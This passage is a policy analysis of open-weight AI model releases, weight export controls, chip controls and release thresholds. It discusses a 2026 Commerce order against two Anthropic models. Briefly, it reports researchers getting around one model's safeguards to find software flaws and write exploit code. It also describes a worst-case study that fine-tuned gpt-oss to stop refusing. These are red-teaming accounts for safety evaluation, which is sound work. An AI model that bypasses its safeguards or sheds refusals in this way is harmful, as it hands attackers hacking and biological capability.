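All these estimates measure gaps that have already closed. Officials usually want to know when today's best closed capability will become available to everyone, and they can measure that only afterwards. UK AISI cautioned in July that its results didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's comparison is right, GLM-5.3 came close about five months after that jump, so a policy that counts on six safe months could already have been too slow.

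### The delay a US limit buys

Suppose the United States stops a company from publishing a model's weights. The lag doesn't tell officials how much time they gain, because it starts when a closed model first has the capability. The gain starts later, on the day the company would have published:

**Delay = the earliest date an equivalent arrives openly from any other source − the date the US model would have been published.**

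If the answer is negative, the delay is zero. "Any other source" includes developers in China and elsewhere, American developers the rule doesn't cover, and thieves who leak a closed model's weights. "Equivalent" means equally capable of the particular harm, even if the models rank differently overall. The analyst should also estimate the first date assuming the limit is in force, because Chinese developers can learn from American open weights, and withholding those weights might slow the Chinese equivalent as well.

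The dates below are invented to show the arithmetic. A closed model gains a dangerous hacking ability on 1 January 2027, and an American company plans to publish the weights of a model with the same ability on 1 March.

| Illustrative case | Earliest open equivalent | Lag behind the closed model | Delay from the US limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A Chinese developer takes its time | 1 July | 6 months | 4 months |
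| Someone leaks stolen weights first | 15 April | 3½ months | About 6 weeks |
| A Chinese developer publishes early | 1 February | 1 month | Zero |

In the last case, the Chinese weights come out four weeks before the American ones would have, so the limit doesn't keep the ability from anyone. Officials won't know in advance which case they are in. If they think the July and February dates are equally likely, the expected delay is two months, the average of four and zero, but there is a 50% chance that the limit won't delay access at all.

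Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026, and Raschka ranks it as the best American open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that scored higher on the same index, had already been available for 27 days. A US rule blocking Ergo would therefore not have delayed public access to that level of general ability, although it might have delayed access to a specific dangerous skill. Raschka puts the leading American open model about three months behind the leading Chinese one. While that gap lasts, restricting American weights will usually delay nothing, unless an American company is about to publish a model that is better than the Chinese ones already available or unusually strong in one dangerous skill.

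Some commentators think even a positive delay isn't worth pursuing. A Lawfare article calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to concentrate on securing their systems. That may be right over several years, but UK AISI treats a lag of a few months as preparation time for defenders who can already use the best closed models.

### What a second release still adds

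Even when the delay is zero, the second model can add danger because it may reach more people, for instance if it needs less hardware. Z.ai later published GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Testers would have to check whether a smaller model keeps most of the hacking ability. If it does, more groups can afford to run it privately.

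Users also build tools around a model, such as software that lets it control other programs. A second model may come with better tools or work with those that attackers already have. Defenders gain from the same improvements, so security could improve or worsen.

Reliability is easier to put into numbers. Kimi K3 completed the simulated company attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times. If "equivalent" means only that a model has succeeded at least once, K3 already qualifies, so the formula gives a delay of zero for publishing a model that succeeds seven times as often. An analyst can reduce this problem by requiring an equivalent model to reach a minimum success rate at a given cost, such as completing the attack in at least half of all attempts for under $100. K3 would not meet that standard, and the delay would run until another open model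 did.

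## Deciding whether to control exports of weights

A weight export control requires a company to get a government licence before sending weights to a foreign country or person. The United States issued one in January 2025 and abandoned it four months later, before companies had to comply. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export law to two closed models from Anthropic, and customers everywhere, including Americans, lost access to them. Neither measure covered weights that a developer had already published, and most of China's strongest models are released by publishing their weights.

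### How the licence system works

The Commerce Department gets its current powers over exports from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS applies them through the Export Administration Regulations, which include a list of controlled items, each with a classification number.

The regulations cover physical goods and technology, which includes information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein, in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), calls weights the cleanest fit for these powers because they are the technology itself. A model's answers, or login access to them, fit much less well.

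Sending a controlled file to a server abroad is an export. So is giving it to a foreign person inside the United States, which lawyers call a "deemed export" because the law treats it as a shipment to that person's home country. A foreign person is an organisation incorporated outside the United States, or anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. This includes an Indian engineer in San Francisco on a work visa, but not a colleague born in India who holds a green card.

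A company that wants to make a controlled export applies to BIS for a licence, unless BIS has written an exception that covers the case. BIS can also announce in advance whether it is inclined to approve or refuse certain applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it will refuse unless the applicant gives it a good reason not to.

Published technology falls outside the regulations, so a company may need a licence to send weights privately to one customer in Brazil but does not need one to post the same weights for the whole world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. *The open-weight paradox* objects that the exclusion leaves most open-source development outside US export controls.

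### The Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first tried to control exports of weights in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule, dealt mostly with chips, but it also created classification 4E091 for weights. The classification covered closed models whose training took at least 10^26 calculations, a figure that also appears in MOFCOM's draft of October 2026.

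BIS used training compute as a proxy for capability, partly because developers set the amount before training begins. It acknowledged that better measures might emerge. Training compute is a poor guide to particular dangerous skills. For example, GLM-5.3 later scored far higher than GLM-5.2 at writing exploits, although the two models share a design.

Under the rule, a company would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country. Companies based in the United States and 18 allied places, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could have received weights without a licence if they took specified security measures, even at their sites in most other countries. BIS would have presumed denial for nearly everyone else. It reasoned that after a single leak, a terrorist group that obtained the file would permanently have all the model's abilities and could send copies to anyone.

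The rule did not restrict most ordinary business. Foreign customers could keep using the models through apps and APIs, and American and allied companies could let their foreign employees work with the weights. The rule also covered the weights of closed models of this size that developers in other countries trained on chips subject to US export rules.

BIS excluded published weights because it knew of no open-weight model trained with 10^26 calculations and judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones. It also thought that, for the time being, the benefits to small companies and independent researchers outweighed the risks. The rule exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, so it would have covered fewer closed models as open models improved.

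On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration dropped the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The bureau told its staff not to enforce it and promised a formal repeal and a replacement.

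A year later, lawyers described the rule's status differently. Harvard Law Review treated it as rescinded, while Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described a policy of not enforcing it. In practice, companies could ignore the weights classification.

### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations to use in defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then got around some of Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

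Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce on 12 June. These letters let Commerce tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce had used them fairly regularly to stop chip companies selling to particular customers in China. This one applied to every foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

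The two sides gave different accounts of why. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks considered the weakness serious enough to help make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that the flaws were minor and already known.

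Commerce's legal case was weak in places. Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in the letter. One was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce used that regulation to require licences for every foreigner, including those from allied countries, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

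It was also doubtful that using a model remotely counts as an export. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that access to software on someone else's servers generally did not. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

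Commerce began to ease the order on 26 June, when a second letter allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed a licence any longer (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The order had lasted 18 days. Anthropic restored general access to Fable on 1 July. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

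The government did gain something from the order. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company also promised officials earlier access to powerful models and faster warnings about misuse. But the order probably did very little to deny foreigners a dangerous ability. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic ran those tests in its own defence, so the results deserve some caution, but the claims are specific enough for others to check.

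The order made foreign customers lose confidence. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model without borders, which they say was no coincidence. Z.ai can't have built a frontier model overnight, so at most the order influenced the timing and the sales pitch. They are more convincing on the broader point that a foreign company that has seen a service disappear on a Friday evening has good reason to keep a model it can run itself.

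They also claim that a ban on foreign nationals bars most engineers at American laboratories from using their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff were born abroad. That is an overstatement, since many people born abroad are citizens or permanent residents, who aren't foreign persons. But Rozenshtein warns that the ban could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

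### What Washington can control now

Washington has had no standing rule for controlling weights since the demise of the Diffusion Rule. Commerce did shut down two of the world's most capable models with a letter, but the letter was an order to one company about closed models. The most important gap is the lack of a standing rule that covers published weights.

| | Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Commerce's letter, June 2026 |
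| --- | --- | --- |
| Who had to obey | Every company | Anthropic |
| Models covered | Closed models above 10^26 training calculations | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
| Foreign customers using an API | No licence | Licence |
| The developer's foreign employees | Exempt | Licence, until 26 June for Mythos 5 and 30 June for Fable 5 |
| Published weights | Excluded | Not at issue, as both models were closed |
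| How it ended | Dropped before companies had to comply | Withdrawn after 18 days |

Commerce could presumably send another letter at any time, and one about weights would have a stronger legal basis than one about access. According to Harvard Law Review, giving a foreign person access to the weights is probably a release of technology. But such a letter can only bind someone who still controls the model. Commerce could not have used one to recall Kimi K3 after Moonshot uploaded it, or to make thousands of strangers delete their copies.

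An American company about to publish its weights would be a harder case. Until it uploads them, the weights are unpublished technology, so Commerce might try to require a licence. The company would reply that uploading is publication, which the regulations exclude, and would probably also invoke the First Amendment. The June order didn't test that argument, because Anthropic had no plans to publish.

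Even if Commerce won, export law would be an awkward way to restrict open models. A separate Just Security article on open-source AI argues that developers would have to check who their users were, which would destroy the open access that makes these models useful. A rule about foreigners would also do little about misuse by Americans. If the aim is to prevent publication altogether, a law about publication would be more honest and would cover misuse by both foreigners and Americans.

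The administration has since taken a different approach. CEPA, a transatlantic policy research organisation, describes a voluntary arrangement in which companies give officials access to frontier models 30 days before release. It applies only to closed models. CEPA also reports that Lutnick was considering ways to encourage American companies to publish more weights, so an export control on open models looks unlikely for now.

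### When a Chinese equivalent makes a control pointless

Export officials have long considered foreign availability, meaning whether a foreign buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere. If the buyer can, a control makes the American seller lose a customer without keeping the buyer from getting such a product.

For physical goods, officials have to consider the quantity of foreign alternatives as well as their quality. A foreign factory that makes a comparable machine tool, but only ten a year, can't supply every buyer cut off by a US control. Quantity matters much less for open weights because anyone can copy the file, though running it still takes hardware. The decision then depends mainly on quality, which for a control aimed at misuse means how capable the foreign model is at the particular harm.

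BIS relied on this reasoning in the Diffusion Rule. It did not control models trained with fewer than 10^26 calculations because foreign developers already offered such models, so a control would have been ineffective. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one because nobody would have reason to steal them.

Some people conclude that Chinese open releases make American weight controls moot, and they are right where the Chinese models are equally capable. If Anthropic's tests are accurate, anyone could have downloaded Kimi K2.7 and used it to do what Amazon's researchers had done with Fable, whatever the Commerce Department ordered.

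Controlling exports of a model's weights can deny foreign users a real capability while the model is still ahead of open ones. In June, nobody had published anything close to Mythos 5 with its safeguards reduced, and in July UK AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. The reason for a control disappears once a comparable Chinese model is published, so officials should reassess it after every major Chinese release and let it lapse when tests show that the new model is comparable.

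Closed weights still need protection from theft despite Chinese releases. A thief would escape the safeguards and monitoring that restrain an API customer, and a leak would eliminate the lag behind the stolen model within a day.

American developers want to store model weights abroad because nearby servers give foreign customers faster service, but every extra site is another place thieves could break into. A licence rule doesn't stop theft by itself, but it lets the government decide which foreign data centres may hold the weights and how well they must guard them. This part of the Diffusion Rule still makes sense. It would do little damage to foreign goodwill, because customers could still use the models through an API.

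A narrow standing rule would therefore be better than either of the measures tried so far. It would cover only closed weights that are clearly ahead of anything people can download, and the criteria for controlling a model would be public. Mayer Brown mentions one route, a temporary classification called 0Y521, which BIS could use once it had identified the technical characteristics that concerned it. Companies would then know before launching a model whether it would be controlled, whereas in June Anthropic found out three days after launch.

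### Controlling chips and the computers that use them

The alternative is to control what Chinese developers need to build the models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage where many people depend on a few suppliers. Published weights have none, because anyone with a copy can share it. Advanced chips are a much better target for controls, because few companies make them and most rely on American technology.

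The United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, with varying strictness. Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* describes how, in January 2026, BIS stopped presuming it would deny license applications for some chips, including Nvidia's H200, and began to judge those applications case by case. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Beijing then discouraged its own laboratories from buying the H200, to create demand for Chinese chips.

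The controls also had gaps. Quartz (2026) reported suspicions in May that Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, after the government stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. BIS replied that companies based in China had needed a licence since 2023, wherever their subsidiaries were. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, data centres that had already received such chips without a licence could keep using them until further notice.

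It is hard to say whether the chip controls have worked. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that they limit the computing power available to Chinese companies, but notes that DeepSeek still released highly competitive open models, partly by using its chips more efficiently. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening controls, and that the controls may have caused this by pushing China to build cheaper, self-sufficient technology.

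The gap might have closed sooner without the controls, so its narrowing doesn't prove that they failed. Leaks also make the controls' effect harder to judge. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, has alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on export-controlled Nvidia chips. If so, K3 is evidence of poor enforcement and offers little evidence of what Moonshot could have done without the chips.

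Chinese developers could also avoid the restrictions by renting time on Nvidia chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer there is American-owned.

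In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security says it wants to prevent companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on shipping chips. The licence applies to the hardware, so BIS doesn't have to argue that logging in to a computer is an export. This makes the rule easier to defend legally than the letter to Anthropic.

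The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. If it leaves Chinese developers with less computing power, they may take longer to train each new model, which would increase the lag.

A rough example with invented figures illustrates the effect of such a delay. Suppose one Chinese developer publishes all the best open models, one every six months, and each trails the best closed model by two months at release. The lag grows to eight months just before the next release, so it averages five. If losing rented chips doubled the time between releases to a year, the lag would grow from two months to fourteen and average eight. Defenders would gain about three months on average, assuming each new model still trailed by only two months at release.

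The real gain could be smaller. Chinese developers may lose only part of their access, since the rule requires licences rather than forbidding rentals. How much they lose depends largely on how BIS interprets "significant". Several of these developers also publish strong models, so a delay at one company matters less if another releases an equivalent in the meantime.

Still, slowing a model's training is one of the few things export law can do about future open weights from China. Another Just Security article, on technological power, is roughly right to argue that controls can gain time, particularly those on the equipment for making advanced chips, but can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

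### Controlling distillation

Chip controls don't stop a Chinese company from training a model on an American model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract abilities from its models this way. Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot also used Anthropic's models to train K3. CEPA notes that distillation is standard practice in the industry, which makes it hard to tell a hostile campaign from an ordinary customer's project.

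Harvard Law Review doubts that the risk of distillation makes access to a model equivalent to a release of its technology, as Commerce might argue. It draws a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and then convert it into object code, which computers run. An expert can laboriously reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the regulations treat only source code as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the chance of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

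The Remote Access Security Act might settle the question, but it would still depend on American companies to notice when someone is harvesting answers in bulk, perhaps through many accounts under false names. Those companies already want to catch such customers, because they are using a product to build its competitor. The government could help by sharing intelligence about who is behind the accounts. It could also punish offenders, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has hinted at sanctions on Chinese companies that distil American models.

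There is no good public estimate of how much distillation has shortened the lag, so nobody can say how much a successful crackdown on distillation would lengthen it. A crackdown would also protect only closed models.

### If the Chinese frontier closes

Foreign availability would be a weaker objection to weight controls if Chinese developers withheld the weights of their next flagship models. Nobody could download a Chinese equivalent of the newest closed American models, so a licence requirement could deny a capability for more than a few months, unless weights leaked or a developer elsewhere released a comparable model openly. The Chinese models already in circulation would remain available, so there would still be no point in controlling anything weaker.

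Foreign customers, however, might still be able to use a Chinese equivalent, because MOFCOM's draft would let Chinese companies keep selling access to restricted models through apps, websites and APIs. If Commerce cut foreigners off from an American model, as it did in June, they could switch to a closed Chinese model almost as easily as to an open one. A control that covered only weights wouldn't push them to switch, because they could keep using the American service.

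Restrictions on chips and remote access would hurt Chinese companies more if they closed their models. When Moonshot publishes a model, customers and cloud companies around the world run it on their own hardware. If Moonshot kept the model closed, it would need enough chips to serve every customer itself, on top of the chips it uses for training. But the restrictions would do less to protect the public from misuse, since criminals couldn't download the model anyway. The case for them would depend more on slowing China's military and companies.

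The same shortage may affect whether China's most capable models stay open. Webster suggests that start-ups without enough chips have less to gain from keeping a model to themselves. The November rule could therefore make Chinese releases less frequent while giving companies such as Moonshot a reason to keep publishing their weights. An order from Beijing to close models would override that incentive.

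If Washington revived the Diffusion Rule as written, it would also give Chinese companies a reason to publish their weights. A Chinese company that trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips would need an American licence to install the weights in, say, a Malaysian data centre. BIS could hardly enforce that inside China, but it could put pressure on the data centre, which needs American chips. The company could avoid the requirement by publishing the weights, which a government worried about misuse should not encourage.

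## Setting release thresholds when foreign weights are already public

A release threshold is the level of capability or risk above which a law or a company's own policy forbids or restricts publishing a model's weights. Export law is poorly suited to limiting releases because it doesn't cover published technology, and no other American law sets a threshold. AI companies do set them, and several take into account what rivals have released. A Chinese release can therefore loosen an American limit even if no one in the United States has decided that the limit was too strict.

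### How the ratchet works

The process has four steps:

1. A Chinese developer publishes a model with some dangerous skill.
2. That model enters the baseline, the set of tools that anyone can already use.
3. An American company that wants to publish a similar model measures its marginal risk against the new baseline and finds that it adds little.
4. The company publishes, and its own model enters the baseline for whoever comes next.

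Each decision is reasonable on its own, because holding back a model achieves little if people can download its equal. But nobody can recall published weights, so the baseline goes up and would not come down even if Chinese developers stopped publishing. This is why people call the process a ratchet.

### Rules that refer to a rival's models

The US government's abandoned Diffusion Rule would have exempted closed models weaker than the best open model, so every stronger open release would have widened the exemption. Companies' policies contain similar clauses.

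Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company won't release a model with a "High" dangerous capability until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a rival releases such a model with weaker safeguards, the framework's "Marginal risk" section lets OpenAI relax its own, provided it finds that doing so wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announces the change and keeps them "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". In May, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach.

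OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a rival means little when the rival has published its weights. Users can remove an open model's safeguards, so almost any safeguards OpenAI kept would be more protective than those that remained.

OpenAI's definition of a dangerous biological capability is much harder for a rival to shift. A model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A Chinese model published in 2026 can't change that baseline, so it can affect only how much protection OpenAI requires for a model rated High.

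Anthropic keeps its models closed, but it has faced the same pressure. Until February 2026, it promised to reduce its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that promise from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) because, it argued, the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused and others carried on. Anthropic may now defend a decision partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If it relies on that argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it must publish an analysis comparing its models with competitors'. If the argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve.

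The policy is stricter if Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone is about to have a model able to automate AI research. Anthropic would then delay as needed until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the policy research centre GovAI, favours honesty about such constraints over promises that a company won't keep. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

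Meta's 2025 framework tied its limit even more closely to what rivals had released. It reserved the highest risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, and a model no longer meets that test once a comparable one is public. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that it might adopt the measures described there only if other developers adopted similar ones.

Tse and colleagues, who include staff of the Chinese developer Z.ai, similarly recommend matching the amount of testing to how an open model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only light checks. Because the best closed models are American, a Chinese developer can justify lighter checks as American companies improve those models, even if its own open model's hacking skill hasn't changed.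 American companies can then point to that open model when they consider a release of their own.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous the larger gpt-oss model could become in the hands of an attacker who had technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but couldn't build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they trained copies of the model to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology or hacking.

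The comparison models were OpenAI's closed o3 and three open models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. All the open models were Chinese, so Chinese releases largely determined how much danger an American release appeared to add.

In hacking, the extra training made little difference, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. On simulated networks, every model failed every scenario unless the testers gave it hints.

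The biology results were closer to OpenAI's High threshold. The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the open models, often by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge, slightly ahead of R1-0528 at finding errors in laboratory protocols, and clearly ahead of the Chinese models on a new troubleshooting test. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, it scored about three to five points above a version of R1-0528 that could browse the web. On most of OpenAI's own tests, it still scored below o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High.

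Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already public but wouldn't significantly advance it. That finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

OpenAI gave its own model the extra training but tested the Chinese models as released, a cautious choice that probably made gpt-oss look further ahead than it was. METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025) examined the method but did not address whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

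In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make the more basic objection that OpenAI measured its model against "a moving target" under its own internal rules. They point out that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. The next company to run OpenAI's test would therefore have started from a higher baseline, whether or not anyone had checked those models.

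Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could reach High or even Critical levels without any one of them looking like a big step.

### Four rounds of releases

Suppose a test of one dangerous skill is scored from 0 to 100, and a model that scores 70 or higher lets an amateur do serious damage. The best open model anywhere scores 40. In each round, a Chinese developer publishes a model, and then an American company does. These figures are invented.

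| Round | China on its own schedule | US limit: only what exists | China: best public model plus 5 | US: best public model plus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| 3 | 55 | 55 | 65 | 70 |
| 4 | 60 | 60 | 75 | 80 |

The two columns after the round number show an American rule that permits releases only up to the highest score already public. The Chinese developer improves by five points a round whatever the United States does, and the American limit rises to match. If the Chinese developer stopped at 50, so would the limit. American releases never raise the highest public score under this rule, but the limit doesn't protect anyone from a foreign developer that keeps releasing stronger models.

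In the last two columns, both sides may publish a model slightly better than the best public one. No release adds more than five points, yet the best public score doubles from 40 to 80. The American company reaches the dangerous score of 70 in round 3, with a model barely better than the one before it.

The climb is this fast only because both sides follow the same rule. If the Chinese developer kept to its own schedule while the American company added five points, the American model would reach 65 in round 4. The example also assumes that both sides can build models good enough to use the whole allowance, since the rule can only remove a reason to hold back a model that a laboratory already has.

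OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss was closer to a "slightly more" threshold than to an "only what exists" one. The model scored a little above the Chinese ones in OpenAI's own biology tests, and OpenAI considered the difference small enough to accept.

Measurement error can turn the stricter rule into the looser one. Suppose both sides allow the release only of models no better than the best public one, but their tests are off by three points in either direction. Each side keeps proposing models that are actually three points better. A developer publishes such a model when the test scores it three points too low, because it then appears level with the best public model, and holds it back when the test scores it three points too high.

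The errors don't cancel out, because holding a model back doesn't lower the baseline. If four out of eight models get through because of errors, the best public score rises from 40 to 52 under a rule that was supposed to permit no increase. A regulator that knows roughly how large the error is can prevent this by requiring a model to score at least three points below the best public one.

Real errors can be much bigger. A badly configured test in Japan made GLM-5.3 look worse at writing exploits than its predecessor, and a company that tested its own model that badly would have concluded that the model was harmless. An inflated score for a foreign model, for example because its developer trained it on the questions in a public test, also makes a company's own release look safer than it is. A company that wants to publish has little reason to look hard for either mistake, which is an argument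 for having someone else run the tests.

### What governments require now

In 2024, NTIA advised monitoring open weights and not restricting them. It also recommended audits of closed models, especially those more capable than any open one, because closed models gave a good indication of what open models would later be able to do. Open models lag closed ones by several months, so these audits can still provide a useful early warning.

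Washington's voluntary 30-day review of new models also covers only closed ones. Mondaq traces it to an order President Trump signed in early June 2026, and officials showed the framework to companies on 4 August. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework applies to models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the company has to limit its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who uses it.

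Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reported that officials at the same meeting were considering including open models. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described preparations to do so. No such change appears to have followed. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

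Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out that the exclusion leaves out the models that worry Washington most, those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A voluntary American review was unlikely to cover them anyway. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), called such a review the wrong tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

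The exclusion matters more for American companies. According to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), Meta sells access to a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1, and plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that Meta's plan to give the newer model away is no reason to exempt it from testing. The framework has its priorities backwards, because it gives officials 30 days to examine closed models but no time to examine open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once the weights are published.

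The "state of the art" standard also rises as the best models improve, so a model with a given hacking skill drops out of the review even though the skill is no less dangerous than before.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, whether or not they publish the weights. The largest developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and all covered developers must report serious incidents to the state. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the law doesn't let the state approve or block a release.

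SB 53 contains a useful defence against the ratchet. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A company therefore can't use that exception to dismiss a risk on the grounds that a Chinese model gives the same answers. However, each company writes its own framework, and the law doesn't stop it from including a clause like OpenAI's about rivals.

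New York's legislature went further in 2025. Its RAISE Act, as first passed, would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. Neither state sets a capability level above which developers must keep weights private.

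The European Union comes closest to a fixed threshold. Its AI Act excuses open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations does. Developers of those models must assess and reduce the risks even if the weights are open and a more capable Chinese model is already public. Özcan and colleagues explain that the EU's voluntary code of practice asks open-weight developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users, because they can't monitor misuse afterwards. The European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but once the weights are published, that would stop only the official downloads.

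### Ways to slow the ratchet

An absolute limit forbids publication above a fixed level of danger, whatever foreign developers have done. Developers therefore have to measure that danger against the technology available at a fixed date. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Tse and colleagues also want developers to suspend a release that crosses certain "red lines", with lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones.

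Once a foreign model has passed an absolute limit, American developers have to hold back a model even though anyone can download an equally capable one. Holding it back is still justified for biological weapons, because an attack could kill a great many people and society takes years to build defences against one. A second model could also make help with such an attack cheaper or more reliable. The case is weaker for hacking, where defenders can use a published model to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Governments should therefore reserve absolute limits for a very short list of harms.

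An absolute limit can change over time. Tse and colleagues argue that whether a model is acceptable depends on how well the society it's released into can withstand misuse. Officials could raise a limit, for instance, once laboratories that make DNA get better at screening their orders. A foreign release alone wouldn't justify raising it, because it doesn't make anyone safer.

For other harms, officials could use a cumulative baseline, comparing each model with what was public on a fixed date and capping the total increase in risk. A company then couldn't justify a series of releases by showing that each adds only a little risk to the one before. Tse and colleagues similarly advise developers to review periodically whether the combined effect of many releases calls for a different threshold.

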